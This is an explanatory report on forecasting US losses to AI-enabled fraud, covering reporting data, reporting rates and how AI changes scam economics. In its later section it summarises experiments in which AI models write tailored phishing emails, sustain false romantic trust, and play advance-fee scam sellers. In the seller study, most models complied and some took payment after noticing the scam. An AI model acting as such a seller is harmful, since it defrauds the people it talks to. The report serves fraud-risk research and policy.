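# Forecasting the growth of AI-enabled fraud losses over the next decade

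## What counts as AI-enabled fraud and what a forecast of it must predict

Fraud is deception for financial gain. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the criminal uses artificial intelligence, usually to write messages, clone a voice or fake a face. People posed as tax officials, suitors and stockbrokers long before software could copy a voice from a short recording, but AI makes these impersonations cheaper to sustain and harder to detect. Governments and banks want to know how much AI-enabled fraud will cost over the next ten years, and the answer depends heavily on what they count.

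Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office that U.S. federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of losses. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model* defines a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain", but adoption is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has treated "scam" and "fraud" as synonyms for decades. The distinction is worth keeping, though, because a scam deceives a person, whereas a thief who buys a stolen card number and uses it commits fraud without speaking to the victim.

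### How the money leaves the victim

The Federal Reserve's *FraudClassifier Model* first classifies fraud by who initiated the payment. In Britain, fraud in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where "push" means that the payer instructs the bank to send it. These payments are hard to stop because the request comes from the genuine customer. If the criminal makes the payment, it is unauthorised.

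Investment scams take the most money in the United States, and the victim usually pays several times. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how the cryptocurrency version usually works. A stranger makes contact by text, advert or dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service and recommends a trading platform that the criminals control. The platform shows profits, and the victim sends more money. When the victim tries to withdraw it, the criminals demand taxes and fees. The platform costs very little. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) quotes a worker trafficked into a Cambodian scam compound who had heard that a replica platform sold for a little over $200.

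In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal hijacks or imitates the email account of a boss or supplier and sends new bank details to an employee, who then makes what looks like a routine payment.

In impersonation scams, criminals pose as a government office, a bank or a well-known firm. Victims pay because they think it will keep them from being arrested or move their savings somewhere "safe". They send the money by bank transfer, deposit it at a cryptocurrency kiosk or read out the numbers on gift cards. Some hand it over in person. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collected cash or precious metals, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint (own calculation).

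Romance scams run for weeks or months before anyone mentions money. Many now end in a fake investment, a hybrid that Gressel and colleagues call romance-baiting. This complicates counting because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so it records the loss under either romance or investment. Its romance category also includes the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble.

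Tech support scams start with a pop-up warning or a fake invoice that gives a phone number to call. They can end in an authorised or an unauthorised payment, as two cases from late 2024 in the FTC (2025) report on older consumers illustrate. One person called the number, was told that an account was compromised, and wired $49,500 as instructed, which made the payment authorised. Another called a similar number, and the scammers took over the account and wired $50,000 themselves, which made it unauthorised.

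In unauthorised card and account fraud, the fraudster doesn't need to persuade the victim to make the payment, though persuasion may come earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier Models Together* gives the example of Zack, a customer who follows a link in a text that seems to come from the bank, enters online banking credentials, and later finds unauthorised payments.

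Synthesis tools, meaning AI systems that produce text, voices, images or video that pass as human or as a particular person, can be used in all of these. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists the main uses. Text generators write content for fake profiles, translate for foreign criminals and remove the grammatical errors that used to give them away. Image generators produce profile photographs and forged identity documents. Criminals can use a cloned voice to ask a grandparent for money or gain access to a bank account, and live video to impersonate a chief executive on a call. In 2026 the FBI warned of an AI-made video of one of its own senior leaders that sent people who wanted to report a scam to a counterfeit IC3 website. Almost all of these uses come before the payment, which still has to go through a bank, card network,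 cryptocurrency exchange or courier.

### All losses, AI-linked losses and AI-caused losses

Public debate confuses three quantities. Total fraud losses are everything victims lose to fraud, whatever tools the criminals used. AI-linked losses come from frauds where the criminal used AI or the victim mentioned it, whether or not AI made a difference. AI-caused losses are those that would not have happened without AI.

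An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that "AI financial scams" already exceed $20 billion a year. That is close to the $20.9 billion in losses that IC3 recorded in 2025 for all internet crime, with or without AI, so the expert probably made the most common mistake, counting all internet crime losses as AI-enabled.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) takes its figure from the complaints that the FBI labels "AI Related" and calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right about how much money went to criminals who used AI, since many victims never notice the AI. But it doesn't follow that AI caused at least that much in losses. The FBI applies the label when a complaint contains a reference to AI, and some references are to what the scammer offered. For example, the FTC's *Prepared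 Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) describes cases against sellers who exaggerated how much money their AI products could make. A victim of such a seller may well mention AI in a complaint even if no synthesis tool played any part in the fraud.

In romance-baiting, AI-linked losses can far exceed AI-caused losses. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already in wide use inside the scam compounds. But the compounds were highly profitable with forced human labour. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only found targets and built their trust. If a chatbot translates for a worker who would have got the money anyway, the loss is AI-linked but not AI-caused.

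The same researchers also ran an experiment that points the other way. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. The agent got 46% of participants to comply with a request, against 18% for the human operator. If that gap carried over to real scams, a human would have achieved 18 of every 46 successes anyway, and AI would have caused the remaining 61% (own calculation). That estimate is unreliable because the sample was small and complying with a request in a study is very different from handing over savings. The calculation also leaves out volume. An operation that can hold ten times as many conversations with AI may find victims it would never have reached otherwise. Even if the agent were no more persuasive than a person, AI would have caused all of those victims' losses, except for the money that some of them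 would have lost to a different scam.

Evidence on AI's role in fraud is scarce. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) that they lacked systematic evidence on how AI might facilitate fraud and cybercrime, and that incident reports rarely specify which AI model was used.

### One scam, five ledgers

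Reported losses also differ from actual losses. Reported losses are what victims say they lost when they complain to an agency or bank. Actual losses are all the money lost, reported or not, and can only be estimated. The reporting rate is the share of actual losses that appears in reports. For 2024, the FTC received reports of about $12.8 billion in losses and estimated actual losses at $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion, depending on the reporting rate it assumed.

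An invented case shows how the headings differ. Ruth, a retired teacher, sees an online video, faked with AI, in which a famous investor recommends a trading club. She joins, chats for a month with an "adviser" and sends $10,000. The table shows what happens to that $10,000 in several versions of the story.

| Version of the story | Actual loss | Reported loss | AI-linked loss | Recorded as AI-linked | AI-caused loss |
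|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video won Ruth over; Ruth complains and mentions it | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The video won Ruth over; Ruth complains but never realised it was fake | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The video won Ruth over; Ruth tells nobody | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| A friend's tip would have led Ruth to pay anyway; Ruth complains and mentions the video | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
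| There was no video; the club sold a bogus "AI trading robot", and Ruth complains about it | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Only the actual loss and the AI-linked loss stay the same, and official data miss the AI-linked loss whenever the victim doesn't spot the fake. The AI-caused loss depends on what Ruth would have done without the video, which nobody can observe. For a single victim, an analyst can offer at best a probability. If there was a 30% chance that Ruth would have kept the money in a world without AI, the expected AI-caused loss is $3,000. Adding up these expected losses over millions of victims gives an estimate that is only as good as the evidence for the probabilities.

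### Four forecasting terms

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly growth that would take a figure from its start value to its end value. It is calculated by dividing the end value by the start value, taking the nth root of the result, where n is the number of years, and subtracting one. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or 38% a year. Measured from 2022, when the total was $10.3 billion, the rate is 27%. The choice of start year has a large effect on a ten-year projection. Growth of 38% a year would bring reported losses to more than $500 billion in 2035, while 27% would bring them to about $220 billion (own calculations). Neither figure is a forecast, because each extends past growth without checking whether such growth usually continues.

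That question calls for a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Suppose 20 earlier kinds of fraud each grew explosively for a few years, and three of them kept growing that fast for ten years. The base rate for a decade of explosive growth would then be three in 20. In practice, the hard part is deciding which past cases are comparable.

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before losses do. Since romance-baiting takes weeks or months to go from first message to first payment, a jump in first messages should come before a jump in losses. An indicator that leads losses by three months can help a bank staff its fraud desk and help forecasters correct a long-range forecast as the years go by, but it is almost no help in predicting losses in 2035.

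A prediction range gives two values and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. A forecaster who gives an 80% range of, say, $30 billion to $120 billion expects to be wrong one time in five. The FTC's span of $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion instead covers a past year and reflects two assumptions about how many victims report, and the FTC attaches no probability to it. A forecast of actual losses is subject to that uncertainty about the present as well as uncertainty about the future.

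### What a ten-year forecast has to specify

A forecast must first specify the country where the victims live, because the criminals are often elsewhere. A forecast of worldwide losses can't be checked against American fraud complaints.

The quantity being forecast needs the most careful definition, because "US fraud losses" can refer to very different amounts. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses 2024 data to estimate actual US losses at $119 billion a year or more, about seven times the $16.6 billion reported to IC3 that year. A forecaster using IC3's figures must choose between the headline total, which includes ransomware and data breaches, and the FBI's narrower category of cyber-enabled fraud, which made up 85% of that total in 2025. A forecast of AI-linked losses must also say whether it counts frauds in which criminals used AI or complaints that mention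 AI, and it should say whether it predicts one year's losses or the sum over the decade.

A forecast should state its currency year because inflation changes what a dollar is worth. If inflation is 2.5% a year, prices rise 28% in ten years, so a loss of $100 billion in 2035 would be worth about $78 billion in 2025 dollars (own calculation). Without the currency year, a reader could mistake 2035 dollars for 2025 dollars and think the forecast 28% too high, or make the opposite mistake and think it 22% too low, even if its reasoning about fraud is sound.

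Finally, a forecast needs a specific end date, such as calendar year 2035. "Within a decade" is too vague because losses may be growing by a quarter each year, and at that rate a one-year difference changes the answer by about a quarter. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a forecast for 2035 could first be checked in the spring of 2036.

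## What American fraud reports measure and what they miss

Forecasts of American fraud losses start from a recent total, which nearly always comes from one of two federal databases. The FBI's IC3 collects complaints about internet crime from people and businesses. The FTC's Consumer Sentinel collects consumers' reports of all kinds of fraud, including scams that begin with a phone call. Both contain only what victims choose to report.

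### How a complaint becomes a statistic

IC3's complaint form has no list of scam types, so people describe the crime in an open text field, according to Bagdoyan's (2026) Senate committee testimony, *Consumer Protection*. FBI analysts read the account, choose a single crime type and settle on an "adjusted loss". They convert foreign currencies when possible and try to remove repeat complaints from the same victim. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, they normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs. The FBI warns that the crime type and the loss can change as an investigation proceeds.

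Analysts can also add descriptors such as "Cryptocurrency" or "AI Related", which cut across the crime types. Adding the $11.4 billion of cryptocurrency losses in 2025 to the $8.6 billion of investment losses therefore counts about $7.3 billion twice. The total itself may also include some double counting. In a recovery scam, a fake law firm or official offers to get stolen money back for a fee, and victims sometimes include their losses from the original scam in their complaints. IC3 recorded $1.4 billion in recovery-scam losses involving cryptocurrency in 2025.

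The IC3 total is not purely American either. Complainants abroad accounted for almost $1.6 billion of it in 2025, or about 8%.

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database combines reports made through the agency's website and call centre with those passed on by other organisations. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts the number of outside sources at nearly 180, including state attorneys general, postal inspectors, Canada's Competition Bureau, Microsoft and Western Union. In 2024 the database received more than 6.5 million reports, 2.6 million of them about fraud and the rest about identity theft or other consumer problems. The FTC doesn't verify the reports, and it deletes them after five years, so nobody can build a long time series from the live database.

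The FBI contributes to Consumer Sentinel, so adding its IC3 total to Consumer Sentinel's would count some losses twice, but neither database fully contains the other. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) found $2.4 billion in reported losses among people aged 60 and over in 2024, excluding IC3's data because the two agencies use different age bands. IC3's figure for that age group was about $4.9 billion (own calculation from the 2025 figure and its growth).

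### Both series, year by year

The table converts both series to 2025 dollars and then to dollars per US resident. This report calculated the conversions from annual averages of the consumer price index, which rose about 24% between 2020 and 2025, and from the US population, which grew from about 332 million to 342 million. The FTC rounds its totals for 2021 to 2023 ("more than $6 billion", for example), and its 2020 figure is derived from its statement that losses have risen nearly 430% since then.

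| Year | IC3, $ billion | IC3, 2025 $ billion | IC3 per person, 2025 $ | Sentinel, $ billion | Sentinel, 2025 $ billion | Sentinel per person, 2025 $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 16 | about 3.0 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 25 | about 6 | 7.1 | 21 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 34 | about 9 | 9.9 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 39 | about 10 | 10.6 | 31 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 50 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 39 |
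| 2025 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 61 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 47 |

Inflation and population growth explain only a small part of the rise. Losses reported to IC3 grew fivefold in current dollars, a compound annual rate of 38%, and nearly fourfold in constant dollars per person, a rate of 31%. Leaving out complainants abroad would cut reported losses for 2025 from $61 to about $56 per US resident.

IC3 recorded $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, of which $17.7 billion came from cyber-enabled fraud. The narrower figure is normally the better base for forecasting fraud.

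The totals for past years also change. The FTC first put Sentinel's 2024 total at $12.5 billion, but by December 2025 it was using $12.8 billion. Losses in 2025 grew 27% from the original figure, or 24% from the revised one (own calculations). A forecaster should compare first releases with first releases or revised figures with revised figures.

### What drives the rise

Investment scams made up 41% of IC3 losses in 2025 and about half of the growth in losses since 2023 (own calculations). Losses to tech support scams more than doubled over those two years and made up another 14% of the growth. BEC was still the second-largest category at $3.0 billion but contributed about 1% of the growth. In Consumer Sentinel, investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of the $15.9 billion that consumers reported losing in 2025.

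Most of the money in investment scams now moves as cryptocurrency, which is also used in other frauds. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency made up 18% of IC3's caseload in 2025 and accounted for 54% of reported losses. The average loss was about $62,600 for these complaints and about $11,500 for all others (own calculation).

Losses reported to IC3 grew between 2020 and 2025 mainly because the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. The number of complaints rose 27%, from 791,790 to 1,008,597. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, so in the latest year the number of complaints rose 17% but the average loss rose only 7% (own calculations). These averages include complaints with no loss, so if fewer people reported phishing emails they had ignored, the average would rise without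 any victim losing more.

The FTC's figures for older adults show the shift towards large losses more directly. They count only reports in which someone lost money.

| Size of loss reported by people aged 60 and over | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

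Inflation pushes some losses over a fixed threshold, but it can explain at most a small part of a 351% increase, since $100,000 in 2024 was worth about $83,000 in 2020 money. Losses over $100,000 made up 5% of older adults' loss reports in 2024 and 68% of the money they reported losing. Among victims of all ages, the 13% who lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93% of Sentinel's losses.

Victims of a fake investment platform or a fake bank security alert can lose all the money they can move. The FTC (2026) describes victims' losses to the security-alert scam as "often limited only by their available funds". Savings therefore limit what each victim can lose. If average losses stop rising during a ten-year projection, total losses can grow only as fast as the number of victims.

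### Why a few large losses make totals volatile

Older adults' losses above $100,000 averaged about $320,000 in 2024, while their median loss was $900. A hundred of these large losses therefore add as much to the annual total as about 35,000 median ones, a number equal to roughly a third of the loss reports older adults filed that year (own calculations). The total changes noticeably if a hundred such victims report in January instead of December, or never report.

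Loss totals vary partly by chance, and a standard formula estimates by how much. When a total consists of about N independent losses, its typical random variation, as a share of the total, is approximately √((1 + c²)/N), where c is the standard deviation of a single loss divided by the average loss. If c is 10, a plausible order of magnitude when most victims lose hundreds of dollars and a few lose millions, a total built from a million losses varies by about 1% from chance alone, and one built from 5,000 varies by about 14%.

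A national total should thus be fairly stable, and totals for a state or a single crime type much less so. One example is IC3's category for goods that buyers paid for and never received, or that sellers shipped without being paid. From 2023 to 2024, complaints in this category fell 2% while losses rose from $310 million to $785 million. In 2025, complaints rose 14% and losses fell to $503 million. The number of victims doesn't explain these swings, so the cause is probably a few very large complaints or a change in how analysts classified complaints.

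Losses aren't fully independent either. One fake trading platform can take money from thousands of people, who tend to discover the fraud together when withdrawals stop. As a result, even national totals vary more than the formula implies.

Errors have the same outsized effect. The FBI's tables for 2025 list $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon but only $193 million in losses of all kinds, which is impossible because the total should include cryptocurrency. The FBI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but analysts may have corrected one or two huge complaints in one table and not in the other.

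### The reporting rate

Everything so far concerns reported losses. Their relation to actual losses is simple:

reported losses = actual losses × reporting rate

If victims lose $100 billion and 5% of that money appears in reports, reported losses are $5 billion. If that share then rises to 6% while total losses stay the same, reported losses rise 20%, to $6 billion.

The reporting rate can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud. Two economists, Grosz and Raval, found that a redesign that made the FTC's reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports, especially from older adults. New contributors to Consumer Sentinel, such as USA.gov in 2024, also add reports. In 2024 the number of fraud reports stayed about the same, but the share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more successful,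 but such a large increase also suggests that the mix of people who report had changed.

The reporting rate that matters here is the share of dollars lost that gets reported, which can change even if no individual becomes more likely to complain. If half of a $100 billion loss consists of small losses reported at a 5% rate and half of large losses reported at a 25% rate, reported losses are $15 billion. If large losses grow to 60% of the same $100 billion, reported losses rise to $17 billion, or 13% more (own calculation). Since large losses have grown fastest, this effect may explain some of the rise in American reported losses.

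### How much Americans actually lose

The FTC estimated actual losses in 2024 by dividing the losses in Consumer Sentinel by assumed reporting rates. The rates come from a study by Raval, an FTC economist, that matched customer records from nine of the agency's cases against complaints in Sentinel. In cases where customers lost less than $1,000 on average, 2.0% had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses.

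For the high estimate, the FTC divided the $154 million from losses under $1,000 by 0.02, which gives $7.7 billion. It divided the other $12.6 billion by 0.067, which gives about $188 billion. The unrounded results add up to $195.9 billion.

The low estimate uses the same method for losses under $10,000, which come to about $19.5 billion (the same $7.7 billion, plus $791 million divided by 0.067). But for losses of $10,000 or more, it assumes that every victim reported, so it adds only the $11.8 billion in Sentinel, for a total of $31.3 billion.

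The two estimates differ only in the assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more, which is 6.7% in one and 100% in the other. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so there is no direct evidence for either rate. Different rates give the following totals for 2024 (own calculations from FTC figures, except for the FTC's two estimates).

| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Actual losses in 2024, $ billion |
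|---|---|
| 6.7% (FTC high estimate) | 195.9 |
| 10% | 138 |
| 14% | 104 |
| 25% | 67 |
| 50% | 43 |
| 100% (FTC low estimate) | 31.3 |

A reporting rate of 100% is certainly too high. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. Some would have found out and complained later, but surely not all.

A reporting rate of 6.7% is probably too low. Reporting more than tripled between Raval's low-loss and high-loss cases, and people who have lost their savings have more reason to complain than people who have lost $2,000. But the FTC often builds its cases from complaints in Sentinel, so the companies it sues may attract more complaints than the average fraudster does. A rate between 10% and 50% seems most defensible, though this is a judgement based on sparse evidence. It would put actual losses in 2024 at roughly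 $45 billion to $140 billion.

Other research measures the share of victims who complain instead of the share of losses reported. Keith Anderson (2021), drawing on FTC surveys, found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. Dividing Sentinel's $12.8 billion by 4.8% would give $267 billion, above even the FTC's high estimate. But in the agency's 2017 survey the median loss was $100 and three-quarters of victims had lost $250 or less, so the 4.8% rate is weak evidence of how often people report losses above $10,000, which account for nearly all the money.

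The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies all $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 by about 7.1 to estimate actual losses of $148.2 billion. The multiplier comes from a 2017 federal survey of 51,200 adults, in which 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the fraud to the authorities. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that this method assumes dollars and incidents are reported at the same rate, and it considers its estimates conservative.

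The 14% reporting rate may not match the share of losses that reaches IC3. If large losses are more likely to reach IC3 than small ones, 14% is too low for dollars and the $148 billion estimate is too high. But the survey asked about law enforcement in general, and a victim who tells only the local police never appears in IC3's data, which would make 14% too high. Later surveys also disagree about the rate. About 10% of American scam victims told law enforcement in a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, compared with 26% in one by the Pew Research Center. The federation's formula gives losses of about $209 billion at the 10% rate and $80 billion at the 26% rate (own calculations).

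The US government has no single official estimate of scam losses that allows for unreported cases. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau produce one together. According to Bagdoyan, the FBI disagreed, arguing that it should not divert law enforcement resources to this work and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection mandate were better placed to lead it. The FTC pointed to its existing estimates, which cover all consumer fraud rather than scams alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is waiting to see what the others do, and it doesn't require people who complain to state a loss. IC3's annual reports don't give a total for scams, but when the auditors asked for one, the FBI gave $10.55 billion for 2023, about 84% of that year's headline total.

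### Are growth rates more trustworthy than levels?

The FTC's two estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of six. Growth rates avoid much of that uncertainty, because a constant reporting rate cancels out. If 5% of losses appear in reports in both years, or 50% in both, reported and actual losses grow at the same pace. Only a change in the rate distorts growth, and the correction is one division:

growth factor of actual losses = growth factor of reported losses ÷ growth factor of the reporting rate

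Losses reported to IC3 grew fivefold between 2020 and 2025, or 38% a year. For more frequent reporting to explain all of that growth, the share of losses that victims report would also have had to grow fivefold, from 5% to 25%, say, which isn't credible. If that share rose by half, actual losses grew 3.3-fold, or 27% a year. Even if it doubled, they grew 2.5-fold, or 20% a year (own calculations).

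A single year's growth is much less reliable. Losses reported to IC3 rose 26% in 2025, but if the reporting rate rose from 5% to 6% that year, actual losses grew only about 5%. Such a small change in the reporting rate could easily go unnoticed.

The agreement between the published series isn't very reassuring either. IC3 and Consumer Sentinel both grew by about a quarter in 2025, but they share some complaints, and a wave of publicity about scams would raise reporting to both agencies at once. The estimates of actual losses are not further evidence, because their growth comes from the reports. The FTC's high estimates were $137.4 billion for 2022, $158.3 billion for 2023 and $195.9 billion for 2024, each about 15 times the reported total. The federation's estimate rose 25.8% in 2025, the same as IC3's total, because it multiplies that total by a constant.

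For past losses, growth over several years is better evidence than the level in any year. This advantage shrinks in a ten-year projection, because an error in the starting level changes every projected year by the same percentage, while an error in the growth rate compounds. Over ten years, 20% annual growth multiplies losses by six and 38% multiplies them by 25 (own calculations). Uncertainty about how much the reporting rate changed between 2020 and 2025 is therefore enough to make two projections for 2035 differ by a factor of four, even if both start from the same level.

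## How AI changes the costs and returns of a scam

A forecaster who extrapolates from past growth assumes that fraud will keep working the way it has. AI could change that by making scams cheaper to run or more persuasive. To judge how much either change would add to losses, the forecaster needs a model of how a scam makes money.

### The scam as a chain

A scam's takings depend on how many people the criminals contact, what share of them reply, what share of those who reply go on to pay, how much each victim pays, and how much of that money the criminals move out of reach before a bank or the police can freeze it. Multiplying these gives the total:

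takings = contacts × reply rate × payment rate × amount per victim × share moved out of reach

Suppose a gang messages 100,000 people, 1% reply, and 2% of those who reply pay $10,000 each. The gang then has 20 victims and takes $200,000. If AI doubles the reply rate and raises the payment rate to 3%, the two gains multiply, and the gang has 60 victims and takes $600,000. But the gang also needs accounts to receive the money, and the last column shows what happens if those accounts can handle only $300,000.

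| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, but accounts can carry only $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Replies | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Victims who pay | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Money sent | $200,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Share moved out of reach | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Takings | $200,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |

With limited accounts, AI triples what victims are willing to send but raises the gang's takings by only 50%.

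The chain also shows how much a gang can afford to spend on a conversation. Without AI, one reply in 50 brings in $10,000, so a reply is worth $200 on average. If a conversation costs the gang $100 in labour, it can break even only by talking to people with at least a 1% chance of paying. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a 0.01% chance is enough. Cheaper conversations can therefore raise takings even if AI is no more persuasive than a person.

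### Contacts and replies

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link. A click is a rough proxy for a reply to a scam message.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups and sent each group a different type of email. The AI's emails did as well as those from human experts. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same click rates, so it is not a second experiment.

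*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for AI in a much larger test, a phishing exercise that a German university ran for its 7,741 staff. The table gives both sets of results, with the 2024 counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of email | Clicked in the 2024 test | Clicked in the 2026 test |
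|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 3 of 26 (12%) | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) |
| Tailored by people | 13 of 24 (54%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Tailored by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Tailored by AI, then checked by a person | 14 of 25 (56%) | not tested |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for AI-tailored emails, calculated from emails sent. The table instead uses emails delivered, as they did for the other groups.

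The overall levels differ partly because of who received the emails. The 2024 participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", while the university staff had read a warning about the exercise a week before it began. The 2024 test also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, whereas the 2026 test used small open models that ran on a single graphics card. The 10% is therefore a low estimate of what better models could achieve. The human score of 24% comes from 99 emails by one senior phishing researcher, so it is weak evidence of how an average criminal would do.

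Even the AI's lead over generic emails is smaller than it looks. Every tailored email went to someone with a public profile, but most generic emails went to staff the researchers had found nothing about online. A control set of 600 staff with public profiles also got generic emails, and their click rates averaged just under 6%. Compared with that group, AI tailoring raised clicks about 1.8-fold, not 2.6-fold (own calculations). More information about a target didn't raise clicks further. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of tailored emails, about half the rate of other recipients.

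The topic of an email can matter as much as whether AI wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 review of phishing experiments, describes a test on 7,225 undergraduates in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked on a threat about course registration. That difference is larger than the one AI made at the German university. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive, but rating an email is easier than deciding whether to click.

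In the experiments, AI tailored scam emails for a few cents each. Czybik and colleagues' system needed about 45 seconds and 3 cents per email, while their human expert needed seven minutes. Heiding and colleagues took 34 minutes to research and write an email by hand and paid about 4 cents for the AI to do it. They estimated that an AI-tailored email earns about $1.72 on average, assuming 53.8% of recipients click, 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft and each theft yields $136. A human expert's email earns almost the same but takes half an hour, so at a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the expert loses $2 an hour while the AI user makes $95.

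The same formula gives a profit of about $17 an hour for AI and $1 for a person when it uses the click rates and writing times of the 2026 test and everything else is unchanged (own calculation). These results depend heavily on the 2.35%, which Heiding and colleagues borrowed from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for crime. At their low value of 0.6%, the AI user would lose about $3 an hour. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into cash, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

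### Payment and amount

No experiment has measured whether AI gets more people to hand over savings, because no ethics board would allow it. The closest experiment with human participants is the romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues. In that study, 46% of participants complied with an AI agent's request to install a harmless app, and 18% complied with a human operator's, but those percentages represent only ten people and four. The AI and the human recommended different apps, which may explain some of the gap. The human operators had six hours of training, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice. Participants had to chat with both the AI and the human for at least 15 minutes a day each, so the experiment skipped the early stage of a real scam, when many targets stop answering.

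The findings about trust are more convincing. Participants rated the AI higher on standard trust scales (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called the conversation "almost addictive". The experiment is good evidence that AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, which is most of the work in romance-baiting, but weak evidence about whether victims would pay.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a scam that ends in payment, using ten AI models to play both the sellers and the buyers. The seller offered free furniture and asked for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended in payment. That rate can't be applied to people, because each buyer had instructions about what would persuade it to pay.

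The whole run cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation, so a single $70 fee would cover about 4,700 conversations. If a worker earning $5.47 an hour spent ten minutes on each conversation, one buyer in 77 would have to pay the fee to cover the worker's wages (own calculations). Scams too small to be worth a person's time could become profitable.

The models' built-in safeguards didn't prevent this. Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery, which protected the buyer. In 133 conversations, the seller took the money even though its reasoning or messages had identified a possible scam.

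Experiments have not measured how much each victim loses, and there are reasons to doubt that AI will change this amount much. The victim's savings limit the loss. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers built the relationship and then handed the victim to senior specialists, who persuaded the victim to invest. All 145 insiders described this handover, and they considered the final stage too important to leave to a machine.

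### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

A cloned voice could raise the share of targets who pay when a scam caller poses as a relative or a boss. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that mistake only 11% of the time with two real people who had similar voices. Another 300 listeners had to say whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

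*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with 50 listeners each. In one, listeners judged voice clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged AI voices that did not copy a particular person to be human only about 40% of the time.

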